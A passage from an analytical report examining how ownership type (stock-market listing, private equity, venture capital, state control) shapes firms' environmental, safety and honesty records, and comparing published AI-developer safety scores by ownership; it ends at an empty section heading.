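A low share price can put pressure on a whole industry. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Firm Devaluation and Green Actions*, measured this pressure in 43 stock markets. They divided each listed firm's market value by its book value, which is roughly its assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. In each country they compared the average ratio for high-emission industries with the average for the rest. The gap was close to zero before 2011, but by 2018 investors valued high-emission firms much lower, relative to book value, than other firms.

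A gap wider by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with a 17.5% fall in high-emission firms' direct emissions the following year, relative to low-emission firms. The high-emission firms also filed 15.6% more patents for environmental technologies. Choi and colleagues matched each listed firm with three private firms of similar sales in the same country and industry. The private high-emission firms showed no comparable fall in direct emissions and no increase in such patents. If new regulations or a change in public opinion had caused the listed firms' cuts, private firms should have cut their emissions too.

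The size of the cuts is less certain. Part of the fall came from listed firms shrinking their operations, and some of the emissions may have moved to private firms. The matching was also imperfect, since the median listed firm had about twice the sales of the median private one. Trucost, the data supplier, estimated some emissions figures. If it estimated a private firm's emissions from its industry and sales, an improvement in that firm's methods would not appear in the data.

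Choi and colleagues' result is compatible with Shive and Forster's because one study measures how firms respond to investor pressure and the other measures how much they emit. A listed firm can respond more than a private firm and still emit more. Suppose a listed firm emits 100 tons a year and a similar private firm emits 67, in line with Shive and Forster's 33% gap. If investor pressure increases by one standard deviation, the listed firm falls to 82.5 tons and the private firm stays at 67. A second such increase would bring the listed firm down to about 68 tons. This is only an illustration, since the two estimates come from different samples.

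A scorecard of AI developers could mislead in the same way. A listed developer that tightens its safeguards after a scandal has shown that it responds to pressure, but its safeguards may still be weaker than those of a private developer that changed nothing.

### Who makes climate promises

Large listed firms are more likely than large private ones to set net zero targets, which are promises to cut greenhouse-gas emissions and balance whatever remains by removing or offsetting it. *A Distinctly Private Pursuit* (Lang, Hyslop and colleagues, 2024) compared the world's 100 largest listed companies with the 100 largest private ones, leaving out state-owned firms. Seventy of the listed companies had a target, against 40 of the private ones. The gap had narrowed only slightly since October 2022, when *$3.1 trillion USD Net Zero Blind Spot Revealed* (Net Zero Tracker, 2022) found targets at 69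 listed companies and 32 private ones.

Half of the private companies were American, so the gap could in principle come from where firms are based. The table breaks down the 2024 figures from Lang and colleagues, and the "Elsewhere" row was calculated by subtraction.

| Headquarters | Private firms with a net zero target | Listed firms with a net zero target |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 of 50 (22%) | 28 of 43 (65%) |
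| EU and UK | 21 of 28 (75%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| China | 4 of 16 (25%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Elsewhere | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Location explains very little of the overall gap. If the private companies had the same geographic mix as the listed ones, and set targets at the same rate in each region as now, about 42 would have targets instead of 40. But the gap varies by region. Listed American companies were about three times as likely as private ones to have a target, while in China the difference was a few percentage points. Private European companies were more likely to have a target than listed American ones.

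Size is harder to rule out. The 100 listed companies had combined revenue of more than $18 trillion and the private ones almost $5 trillion, so the average listed company was more than three times as large. Campaigners favor large targets. John Lang of Net Zero Tracker told The Japan Times (2024) that private firms lag because they face less market and public pressure and because regulation is lacking. The count is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

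Listed companies with targets were also more likely than private ones to have published a plan for reaching them (56 of 70, compared with 8 of 40). Lang and colleagues conclude that many of the private companies are not credibly pursuing their targets. That may be too harsh, because a company without outside shareholders has less reason to publish a plan even if it has one. Private companies with net zero targets were more likely than listed ones to have set interim goals (63% against 50%).

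Mars, the family-owned maker of snacks and pet food, shows that a private firm can do well on one measure of commitment and poorly on another. Its emissions target covers its suppliers and the use of its products, and in 2023 it pledged to spend $1 billion on climate measures over three years. But Lang and colleagues found no published plan for the period after 2030 and no public annual emissions report.

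### What happened to the promises

Most net zero targets fall due in 2050, so nobody can say yet which firms will keep them, but older climate targets have expired. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce emissions by 2020, using their reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate information. Of these companies, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 reported missing them. The other 320 stopped mentioning their targets and never reported the outcome.

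The success rate depends on how one counts the 320 companies with missing results. It is 88% if they are left out and 61% if they all count as failures. Jiang and colleagues could use emissions data to check those that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, and 63% of them would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, the overall success rate would be about 72%. Anyone scoring AI developers faces a similar choice when a company removes a promise from its website without announcing a decision.

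These companies faced almost no consequences for breaking the promise. Journalists covered only 3 of the 88 acknowledged failures. Share prices, environmental ratings and shareholder proposals did not change significantly after companies missed their targets. Announcing the targets, however, had improved the companies' environmental ratings and the tone of their press coverage.

Three of the 88 failures were exposed, so q is about 3.4%. In the earlier example, where keeping a promise cost $50 million, a firm that cared only about money would keep its word only if exposure would cost it at least almost $1.5 billion. If about 200 of the vanished targets were also failures, q falls to around 1% and the required loss rises to nearly $5 billion.

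Exposure did seem to hurt companies when it happened. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell about 4% and 6% relative to the market in the two weeks or so after their missed targets made headlines, though two cases cannot establish a pattern. All three companies in the news had admitted failure in their own reports, whereas only a third of the failed companies whose reports the researchers found had done so, so outsiders may have reacted more to the admission than to the missed target. Targets were more likely to disappear in countries that require environmental disclosure, possibly because companies there found it easier to drop a target quietly than to report missing it.

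Jiang and colleagues did not report results separately for listed and private companies, but at least nine in ten were listed, since 942 of the 1,041 had enough share-price data for the market tests. The study therefore mainly shows how listed firms treat their promises. It gives no reason to think that a stock-market listing is enough to make companies keep them, and it can't show whether private firms do better or worse.

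These findings help explain how listed firms can promise more and respond more to pressure without behaving better on average. Suppose a company cares only about money and gains A from announcing a promise. It will make the promise whenever A exceeds either the cost of keeping it, K, or the expected loss from breaking it, qL.

If keeping a promise costs $50 million and exposure costs $500 million, as before, but the chance of exposure is only 3.4%, then qL is $17 million. A listed company gains $30 million from the announcement, perhaps because funds that follow environmental ratings buy its shares, so it makes the promise and breaks it. A private company would gain only $5 million, so it promises nothing. Neither spends the $50 million, so apart from the announcement they behave identically.

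If a scandal elsewhere raised the cost of exposure to $2 billion, the expected loss would rise to $68 million and the listed company would start to comply. The private company, which made no promise, would carry on as before. An observer comparing the two after the scandal would conclude that listed firms are more trustworthy, but would have seen no difference in their conduct before it.

Most of the real companies that Jiang and colleagues traced met their targets, so they were more reliable than the company in this example. Some targets were probably cheap to meet, and some managers presumably wanted to meet them anyway. Success rates were lowest in materials and energy, where cutting emissions tends to be hardest. AI developers' promises also differ in cost, so a high overall rate of compliance may be weak evidence that developers keep the expensive ones, such as a promise to delay a profitable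 model.

### Firms choose whether to list

Any comparison of listed and private firms has a selection problem, because firms choose which group to join. A family that cares about the town around its factory may refuse to sell shares to outsiders. Private firms would then look cleaner even if listing changed nobody's behavior. But an owner with something to hide may also stay private to avoid questions, which would make private firms look worse. Fast-growing companies often list to pay for expansion, and a plant running at full capacity may have more accidents under any owner.

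Researchers can adjust for a firm's size, industry and debt, but not for how conscientious its owner is. Shive and Forster tried to reduce this problem by estimating how likely each firm was to be private, given its other characteristics, and adding a correction based on that estimate. Their results did not change, but such a correction works only if it captures the real reasons firms list. They also looked at 21 firms that switched between listed and private ownership and found that emissions were generally lower under private ownership. They did not draw a strong conclusion from this, because a company that changes its listing status usually changes in many other ways.

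Gilje and Wittry's study of mines comes closer to a fair test, because it compares each mine before and after a change of owner, and safety was not already getting worse before the change. A single mine is also usually too small a part of a company to be the reason it listed on the stock market. But listed buyers may choose mines where they see room to raise output, which could explain some of the later violations.

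Firms also choose whether to make promises. The companies with 2020 climate targets already had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, while companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the latecomers had seen that missing a target had few consequences. If so, more companies may sign an AI safety pledge as they learn that breaking it has few consequences, and the behavior of the first signatories may not predict that of later ones.

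A better design would compare companies that all tried to list, some of which failed for reasons unrelated to their conduct. *The Impact of IPOs on Workers* (Baghai, Silva and Soares, 2025) used this design to study wages at 153 Swedish firms that filed to go public between 1998 and 2011, some of which withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the stock market falls while they are collecting orders from investors, and a general fall in the market has little to do with how any one of them treats its staff. The paper therefore uses market returns in those weeks to separate the effect of listing from differences between the firms that listed and those that withdrew. Completing a listing raised wages by around 15%.

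The same method could show how listing itself affects companies' pollution or safety promises. But it needs dozens of companies, and only a handful of frontier AI developers have ever tried to list. OpenAI's postponement can't substitute for a withdrawn offering, because the company's own managers chose to wait, and their reasons may also affect how they treat its safety commitments.

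## Private equity, venture capital and state owners in other industries

A private company may belong to a family that plans to keep it for generations or to a fund that plans to sell it in five years. The lower emissions that Shive and Forster found at independent private firms did not extend to firms controlled by private equity funds. "Private" is therefore too broad a category to predict much about conduct. Private equity funds, venture funds and governments have different goals and concerns for the companies they own.

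### Private equity and legal liability

Private equity funds usually sell a company within three to seven years of buying it, and their managers typically keep 20% of the profits (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*). The funds also control the company's board and often pay executives partly in shares, so everyone who makes important decisions gains when the company's value rises. Harm the company causes threatens the sale price only if it costs the company money, for example through a lawsuit or a large fine.

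*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) tested how these incentives affect pollution in the American oil and gas industry. The data cover 166,279 fracked wells, where companies pumped water and chemicals underground at high pressure to crack the rock. Companies completed 6,571 of these wells after a private equity buyout. Drillers report the chemicals they use in each well, and Bellon looked for nine toxic ones, including benzene and lead. Fracking is exempt from important federal water rules, so drillers could legally use these chemicals, but they risked liability if the chemicals contaminated someone's water.

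Bellon compared each company's wells in states that enforced environmental law strictly with its wells in more lenient states in the same year, then subtracted the same difference for companies without a private equity owner. After a buyout, wells in strict states became about 25 percentage points less likely to contain a toxic chemical, relative to wells in lenient states. That is a large effect, since only 27% of all wells contained one.

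Comparing wells within one company rules out many other explanations, such as new technology that the owner introduces everywhere. But it measures only the gap between strict and lenient states, which could widen because companies became cleaner in the strict states or dirtier in the lenient ones. An earlier draft, Bellon (2021), reported average falls of 70% in the use of toxic chemicals and 50% in carbon dioxide emissions measured by satellite, but the abstract of the 2022 version no longer includes these figures. When Bellon used a state's support for the Democratic Party as the measure of legal risk, the gap was 52 points, almost twice the share of wells that contained any toxic chemical. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

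A dispute over fracking rules on federal land provided a better test. In 2015 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land and Native American reservations, issued new restrictions on fracking there. A court blocked the restrictions before they took effect, and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. In January 2018 California and environmental groups sued over the withdrawal, which made regulation more likely again. For roughly two years, drillers on this land had little reason to fear new federal rules, while the rules elsewhere stayed the same.

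Companies with private equity owners responded in 2017, when their wells on the affected land became about 40 percentage points more likely to contain a toxic chemical, relative to their other wells and to the same difference at other companies. The effect faded after the 2018 lawsuit. Bellon found no sign that wells on this land were already becoming dirtier before 2015. But the sample is small. Only about 6% of wells were on such land, so if companies with private equity owners drilled there as often as others, the estimate depends on roughly 420 wells over a decade.

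The fund's control of the company seems to matter more than the money it provides. In some oil and gas deals, a private equity fund pays for a group of wells in return for part of the income, but the drilling company's managers still make the decisions. Bellon found almost no difference between strict and lenient states in these deals.

Strong incentives can thus make a company more or less careful. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and skipping it adds $80 million in expected legal costs. Taking the precaution makes the company $30 million more valuable, and an executive who receives 5% of any gain earns $1.5 million from it. If a change in the law reduces the expected legal costs to $20 million, the same executive earns $1.5 million by skipping the precaution. An executive on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer either choice.

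Buyout debt can make liability less of a deterrent, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for all the damage it has done. Bellon found that the use of toxic chemicals at companies that later filed for bankruptcy rose steadily until the year of the filing and then fell. Campaigners have made a similar complaint about abandoned wells. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private Profits, Public Risks* (2023) estimates that taxpayers could have to pay up to $380 million to clean up nearly 2,700 wells backed by private equity on federal and tribal land.

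Lenders can also restrain a company if they share its liability. A 1996 US law reduced lenders' responsibility for cleaning up polluted property that borrowers had pledged as security. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon found that the affected borrowers polluted more after the change and cut their investment in pollution controls by 14.7%.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Gupta and colleagues studied nursing homes, where harm is much harder to trace. They followed about 12,400 for-profit American homes from 2000 to 2017, and private equity funds bought 1,674 of them. They also had records for 4.2 million patients whose short stays were covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. These patients were usually recovering after hospital treatment.

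The homes admitted healthier patients after the funds took over, so a simple comparison of deaths before and after a buyout, which shows a rise of only about 2%, understates any effect of the buyout. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live. They calculated how much nearer each patient lived to the closest private equity home than to the closest other home, and split the patients into two halves by this measure. In the half living relatively near a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% in the other half, but the two halves were almost identical in age and health. If deaths are higher in the first half, the private equity homes are therefore the likely cause.

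By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounted to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. Homes showed no comparable rise before funds bought them. The effect also remained in the five largest deals, where the chains stayed about the same size, so it was probably not due to small homes joining large companies.

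Changes in staffing may explain part of the increase. Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, spent about 3% less time per patient. Registered nurses, who are more highly trained, spent about 10% more. Registered nurses matter for medical care, but regulators also watch their staffing closely, and a home needs a minimum number of them to receive Medicare payments. Deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients, who may depend less on skilled medical treatment than on help moving about and clean surroundings.

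Nursing homes have little financial reason to provide care that nobody can easily measure. Medicare pays a fixed amount per day regardless of quality, and earlier research cited by Gupta and colleagues found that patients respond weakly or not at all to published quality ratings. Ratings fell after buyouts, but only at homes that got an above-average share of their income from Medicare. Regulators and inspectors can count registered nurses much more easily than they can tell whether an assistant noticed an infection in time.

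Bellon uses this difference to explain why studies of private equity reach different conclusions. Other researchers found better restaurant hygiene and fewer workplace injuries after buyouts, but worse results in nursing homes and for-profit colleges. A customer with food poisoning or an injured worker can often identify who is responsible and sue, while the family of an 85-year-old who dies after a nursing-home stay may never learn that staffing contributed. The explanation is plausible, but Bellon applied it to these industries after their results were known, so those results don't independently test it.

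The effect of private equity ownership may also depend on competition. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which it increased nurse availability where nursing homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Other studies found that homes owned by private equity did as well as others, or better, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Funds tended to buy larger, urban homes, so a buyout could affect a typical American nursing home differently.

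Private equity funds control few, if any, frontier AI developers, so these studies are mainly useful as evidence about incentives. An AI developer under strong pressure to raise its value would probably work hard to prevent failures that customers could trace to it and sue over, but it would have less reason to pay for safeguards that outsiders cannot assess. A published safety framework is like the number of registered nurses because anyone can check it, while the hours that staff spend looking for dangerous behavior in an unreleased model are more like the assistants' hours.

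### Venture capital and founders' power

A venture fund expects a few of its companies to produce most of its profit. A fund that puts $5 million into each of 20 companies loses at most $5 million, or 5% of its money, if a scandal destroys one. If another grows a hundredfold, the fund gains $495 million. So it has a strong reason to encourage rapid growth and a much weaker one to pay for precautions at each company. It may worry more about missing the next great success than about one company failing, especially if founders can choose between many investors.

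Venture investors can still supervise a company closely when they have seats on its board, but they have lost some of that power. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the chance that venture investors controlled a start-up's board after its second round of funding fell from 60% in 2003 to 25% in 2013. Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has described how start-up shareholders also come into conflict with one another, as well as with founders. For example, investors who are repaid first may prefer a safe sale, while founders and employees with ordinary shares may prefer to take a risk for a larger return.

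Private companies also face less outside scrutiny. American law prohibits fraud in the sale of any company's shares, but Pollman (2021) argues in *Private Company Lies* that enforcement is relatively light in private markets. Start-ups operate under what Pollman, quoted by Penn Law, calls the "pressure, opportunity, and rationalizing culture that can foster misconduct and deception". The misconduct can harm customers, employees and others who never chose to take an investment risk. Pollman has also studied "corporate disobedience", in which companies deliberately break the law, sometimes while trying to innovate. Companies willing to do that may also disregard voluntary commitments.

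Theranos, a start-up that falsely claimed to have transformed blood testing, shows why investors in private companies struggle to punish deception. Shareholders in a listed company can sue as a group because courts presume that they all relied on the market price, which a lie would distort. A judge refused to apply that presumption to Theranos because its shares did not trade on an efficient market. Its false claims also harmed patients, some of whom received wrong diagnoses or late treatment. Renee Jones, who oversaw company disclosures at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in the Legal Talk Network's *We need to rein in Silicon Valley unicorns, says law prof* (2026) that Theranos's investors would probably have demanded more proof if they had expected the company to go public.

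Pollman suggests several ways to make private companies more accountable. Regulators could bring more cases, start-up employees could receive more information about the company whose shares they hold, and outside gatekeepers could have a stronger role in monitoring. These changes would raise q, the chance of discovery, without requiring a company to list its shares.

Dyck, Fang and colleagues compiled the largest dataset on misconduct at venture-backed companies, with 614 cases in which American start-ups founded since 2000, or their founders, were accused of fraud. In a typical year, about 0.5% of companies that had raised at least $10 million were committing fraud that later came to light, compared with a rate of about 1% that they cite for listed companies. Fraud at a private company is probably less likely to be discovered, so the lower rate does not show that start-ups are more honest.

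To make detection more equal, the researchers compared companies that had recently gone public, since all of them faced similar disclosure rules and attention. After adjusting for industry, year, size and growth before listing, venture-backed companies were 54% more likely than others to face a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many investors, over conduct in the first two years after listing. The researchers think fraud uncovered so early mostly reflects how the company was run while it was private. If so, an AI developer's conduct in its first two years on the stock market may reflect the influence of its former owners more than that of its new shareholders.

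Start-ups with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to begin committing fraud than those where venture investors held or shared control. The pattern also held within the same company over time. Each additional investor raised the likelihood of fraud by about 8%, perhaps because investors with small stakes leave supervision to one another. Start-ups that first raised money when valuations in their industry were high were also more likely to commit fraud later, possibly because investors competing to get into a deal ask fewer questions.

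Founders accused of fraud later started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who were not accused. Founders may therefore lose little personally from being caught, at least if they avoid prison. This weakens the argument that founders will keep their promises because they need investors to trust them again.

The evidence on venture capital and safety is thin. Investors were victims in 89% of the SEC cases and the general public in only 6.5%, and lying to investors is different from polluting a river or skipping a safety test. No study of accidents or pollution at venture-backed companies appears to be as thorough as the research on coal mines or nursing homes. The fraud data suggest that founder control and having many investors make deception more likely, but they don't show whether a venture-backed AI developer is more likely to break a promise to test its models.

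### State owners and political instruction

A government may want its companies to provide jobs, secure energy supplies or reduce pollution, and it can accept lower profits in return. *A behavioral theory of Leviathan Inc* (2024) argues that state owners value stable performance more than competitiveness. Managers of these companies often depend on officials for their jobs, so they may worry more about displeasing a ministry than about a falling share price.

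*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) compared the environmental ratings of 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries between 2004 and 2017. A company counted as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of it. On a scale of 0 to 100, state-owned companies scored 3.3 points higher than others after adjustments for country, industry, size and finances. They also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets, though emissions figures were available for less than half of the sample.

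Like many scorecards of AI developers, the ratings have the weakness of relying heavily on what companies publish in reports and on websites, though they also use news coverage and information from campaign groups. State-owned companies' advantage was clearest in using fewer resources and developing cleaner products. Their advantage in efforts to reduce emissions and waste was no longer statistically reliable after all the adjustments. The study covered only listed companies, so it gives no direct evidence about an organization that a government owns outright, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

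Hsu and colleagues then looked at how companies reacted when environmental dangers became more prominent. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, state-owned companies' ratings rose about three points more than those of other companies. The increase was larger among utilities, especially in countries with more than ten nuclear reactors. State-owned companies also improved more after unusual heat and drought. These comparisons make it less likely that governments simply happened to own cleaner companies, but Fukushima also changed energy policy, which could have affected state-owned utilities more than others.

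Political control is a clearer explanation. State-owned companies improved their environmental ratings after their governments moved to the left. The effect came from direct stakes held by the company's own government, while stakes held by foreign governments and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, made no detectable difference. The effect was also weaker at companies that did more business abroad. This suggests that domestic officials were asking for cleaner conduct. If AI developers behave similarly, a foreign sovereign wealth fund that buys a stake in one will have little effect on whether it keeps its safety commitments.

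State ownership does not guarantee a high environmental rating. In China, governments owned 73% of the companies in the sample, but the average environmental rating was 29.9, compared with 53.5 across all countries. State-owned companies also scored lower on corporate governance before adjustments for other differences. Some of their environmental spending may have served their managers' own interests, since ratings were higher when the chief executive was close to retirement or had held the job for a long time.

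Kao, Fung and Li found that the social-responsibility work of state-owned Chinese firms appeared to serve the government's interests rather than those of customers, workers or neighbors. Managers also overspent on it for political reasons or to build their own reputations. Such a firm may do a lot of visible good while neglecting a problem that officials haven't asked about.

Officials must also be willing and able to enforce what they ask for. Liang and Langbein (2021) studied sulfur dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from burning coal, in Chinese provinces. Emissions were lower where state-owned firms were more dominant, but reliably so only in provinces with few corruption investigations. The reason is uncertain, because few investigations could mean either honest officials or weak enforcement of anti-corruption law. Formal performance targets did not detectably change the effect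 of state ownership.

A state owner can therefore replace reputation with political instruction. Officials may be able to demand test results that no journalist could obtain, which raises q. They can also dismiss a manager who disobeys, which makes L large for the person making the decision. But the officials choose which promises to enforce, so public anger matters only if it changes what they want. A state-owned developer may keep a costly promise that a listed rival would break if officials want a safe model, but officials who want to release a model before another country does will push the developer to skip the tests.

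Governments often want both growth and safety. *Government's green grip* (Wang, Wijen and Heugens, 2018) describes China's government as central to both promoting economic activity and protecting the environment. A state that owns an AI developer could face a similar conflict between national competitiveness and caution. Published safety scores for Chinese AI developers can't show how state owners resolve this conflict, because most of the leading developers are not state-owned.

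### Pressure by type of owner

The table also includes the listed and independent private firms from research on pollution and workplace safety. Every row is based on other industries, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

| Owner type | Strongest pressure | Weakest pressure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market investors | Share prices, journalists and inspectors, when harm is visible | Rare dangers and spending that outsiders cannot see | Many large studies, but their results conflict |
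| Families, founders or cooperatives | The owners' own values and their ties to neighbors | Share prices and public disclosure | Moderate: few private firms publish data, and owners choose whether to list |
| Private equity funds | Lawsuits, fines and new rules that would lower the sale price | Harm that victims cannot trace and quality that customers cannot judge | Strong designs in two industries, but little direct relevance to AI ownership |
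| Venture funds | The need to grow quickly and attract more money | Supervision of founders and outside scrutiny before listing | Thin: substantial data on fraud, very little on safety |
| Governments | Instructions from domestic officials | Public criticism that officials ignore | Broad international data, but mostly ratings of listed firms |

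## Published scores of AI developers, sorted by owner

Evidence on AI developers themselves comes mainly from four published scorecards, each rating nine to sixteen companies. None of the raters grouped the companies by owner, so this report calculates the averages below for listed and private firms from the published scores. It classes each company by its status when the raters gathered their evidence. On the two scorecards that cover safety practices most broadly, listed and private firms have almost the same average score.

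### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company red-teams its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether this work covers all the dangers the commitment names. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had released by December 31, 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and no point if the researchers found no such document.

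Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, or nearly a quarter, which the whole team then settled. That averages about seven disputed indicators per company, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 4 (13%). The ten listed companies earned 160 of 300 possible points and the six private ones earned 96 of 180, so both groups average 53.3%.

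The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, but its tables give them 47% and 40%. The tables are probably right, because they fit the paper's group averages. With the lower scores, the averages would be 52.3% for listed firms and 52.8% for private ones. The tables also give Palantir all three points for protecting model weights, which would leave ten companies with none, rather than eleven.

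Membership in the Frontier Model Forum predicts the scores much better than ownership does. The Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to promote the safe development of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The table splits both groups by ownership.

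| | Listed firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 70.8% (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft) | 81.7% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Other signatories | 41.7% (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce) | 39.2% (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI) |
| All | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Private firms score 11 points higher than listed firms inside the Forum. Outside it, listed firms lead by 2.5 points. Apple alone greatly affects the second comparison. Excluding Apple, listed firms outside the Forum average 47%.

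Joining the Forum probably did not cause most of the 34-point gap. All six members earned a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, largely through the Forum, but that point is only 3.3% of the total. The Forum also publishes technical reports meant partly to help members keep their commitments. A simpler explanation is that its members train the most capable models, which the commitments were written for. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't build models.

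The date of signing predicts the scores too. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. But six of the seven are the current Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early does not seem to have been enough on its own for a high score.

Founder control of the votes makes no visible difference to the scores of the Forum's four publicly traded members. Founder-controlled Google and Meta average 71.7%, compared with 70.0% for Amazon and Microsoft.

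Listed and private firms have equal totals but earned their points in different areas. Listed firms earned 14 of 30 points for helping with society's greatest challenges, such as by supporting climate research or training workers, while private firms earned 3 of 18. For red-teaming, private firms earned 9 of 18 points and listed firms 8 of 30. This pattern resembles McDonnell and King's finding that boycotted firms respond by publicizing their good works. However, Anthropic and OpenAI earned six of the private firms' nine red-teaming points. The other four private firms earned 3 of 12, about the same rate as the listed firms.

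Fourteen companies received full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no model that produces either. Leaving out the four labeling indicators lowers the average score to 47.7% for listed companies and 46.8% for private ones, so the two remain close.

A developer can earn a point for a commitment while also acting against it. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to reward any constructive step because the commitment does not specify what protecting children involves.

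### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but includes Mistral and three Chinese developers, none of which signed the White House commitments. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

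Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each taking the domains closest to their own field. Grades ran from F, worth 0, to A+, worth 4.3. The experts chose how to weight the indicators within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

The cutoff date affects the classification of three of the nine companies. Z.ai had already listed its shares by then, but Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, had not, so Anthropic and xAI count as private here.

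| Company | Status on June 3, 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey | Had published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Listed | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent | 0.87 | No | No |
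| xAI | Private | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | No | No |

The four listed companies average 1.27 and the five private ones 1.28. Private firms hold the top two places and the bottom three, so private ownership is a weak predictor of a developer's score.

The result also depends on which companies count as listed. If Anthropic and xAI counted as listed, as they would have by December 2026, the listed average would rise to 1.40 and the private average would fall to 1.03. A researcher who matched the June scores with December ownership would conclude that listed firms were safer, although the scores describe what Anthropic and xAI did as private companies.

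The four Forum members in the index again scored much higher than the rest, averaging 2.07 compared with 0.64 for the other five companies. As on the White House scorecard, private firms lead among members (2.47 against 1.67) and listed firms lead among the others (0.88 against 0.48). But the same four companies account for much of the result on both scorecards, so the second result only weakly confirms the first.

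Three of the four listed companies answered the institute's 35-question survey, compared with two of the five private ones. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to cooperate, but the survey answers also gave the experts more to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

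Listed firms score lower than private ones on information sharing but higher on current harms, a domain that assesses how models behave using safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Converted to numbers, the grades for information sharing average 1.5 for listed firms and 1.7 for private ones, while those for current harms average 1.5 and 1.1. We would expect the opposite pattern if listing mainly made companies publish more.

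That second gap depends on very few companies. xAI received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors. If xAI had received a C, the two averages would have been the same.

One of the index's governance indicators measures whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic received the highest governance grade, a B, so any link between its unusual structure and its high score comes partly from the design of the index. The institute also found that companies under both kinds of ownership, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

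### Who published the framework promised in Seoul

Zhang and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the same total. The table sorts all twenty signatories by location and by ownership at that time. It lists G42 separately from private firms because the company has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers.

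| Signatories that published a framework | Listed firms | Private firms | Abu Dhabi organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | None |
| Elsewhere | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 6 of 8 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 2 |

Listed firms kept this promise more often than the others (75% compared with 50%). But if the eleven frameworks were assigned at random among these eighteen companies, listed firms would get at least the six they have about 28% of the time. Among American companies, the rates are almost the same, at 83% for listed firms and 80% for the others.

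The signatories differ more clearly by location. Nine of the eleven American companies published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 4% of the time. This is only suggestive, because sorting twenty companies in several ways is likely to produce some large gap.

The comparison between listed and private firms depends on whether IBM and Samsung kept the promise, since they published only the partial documents that METR describes. If those documents count, all eight listed firms kept the promise, compared with half of the private firms. Chance would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

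The strict count is closer to what the companies promised, but the lenient count may still be informative about ownership. All eight listed signatories published a document of some kind, while five private ones published none. Listed firms may feel more pressure to publish, but a simpler explanation is that all eight are large companies with staff to write such documents.

Z.ai still had no published framework five months after its shares began trading in Hong Kong, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral, which remained private, had not published one either.

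### What the frameworks contain

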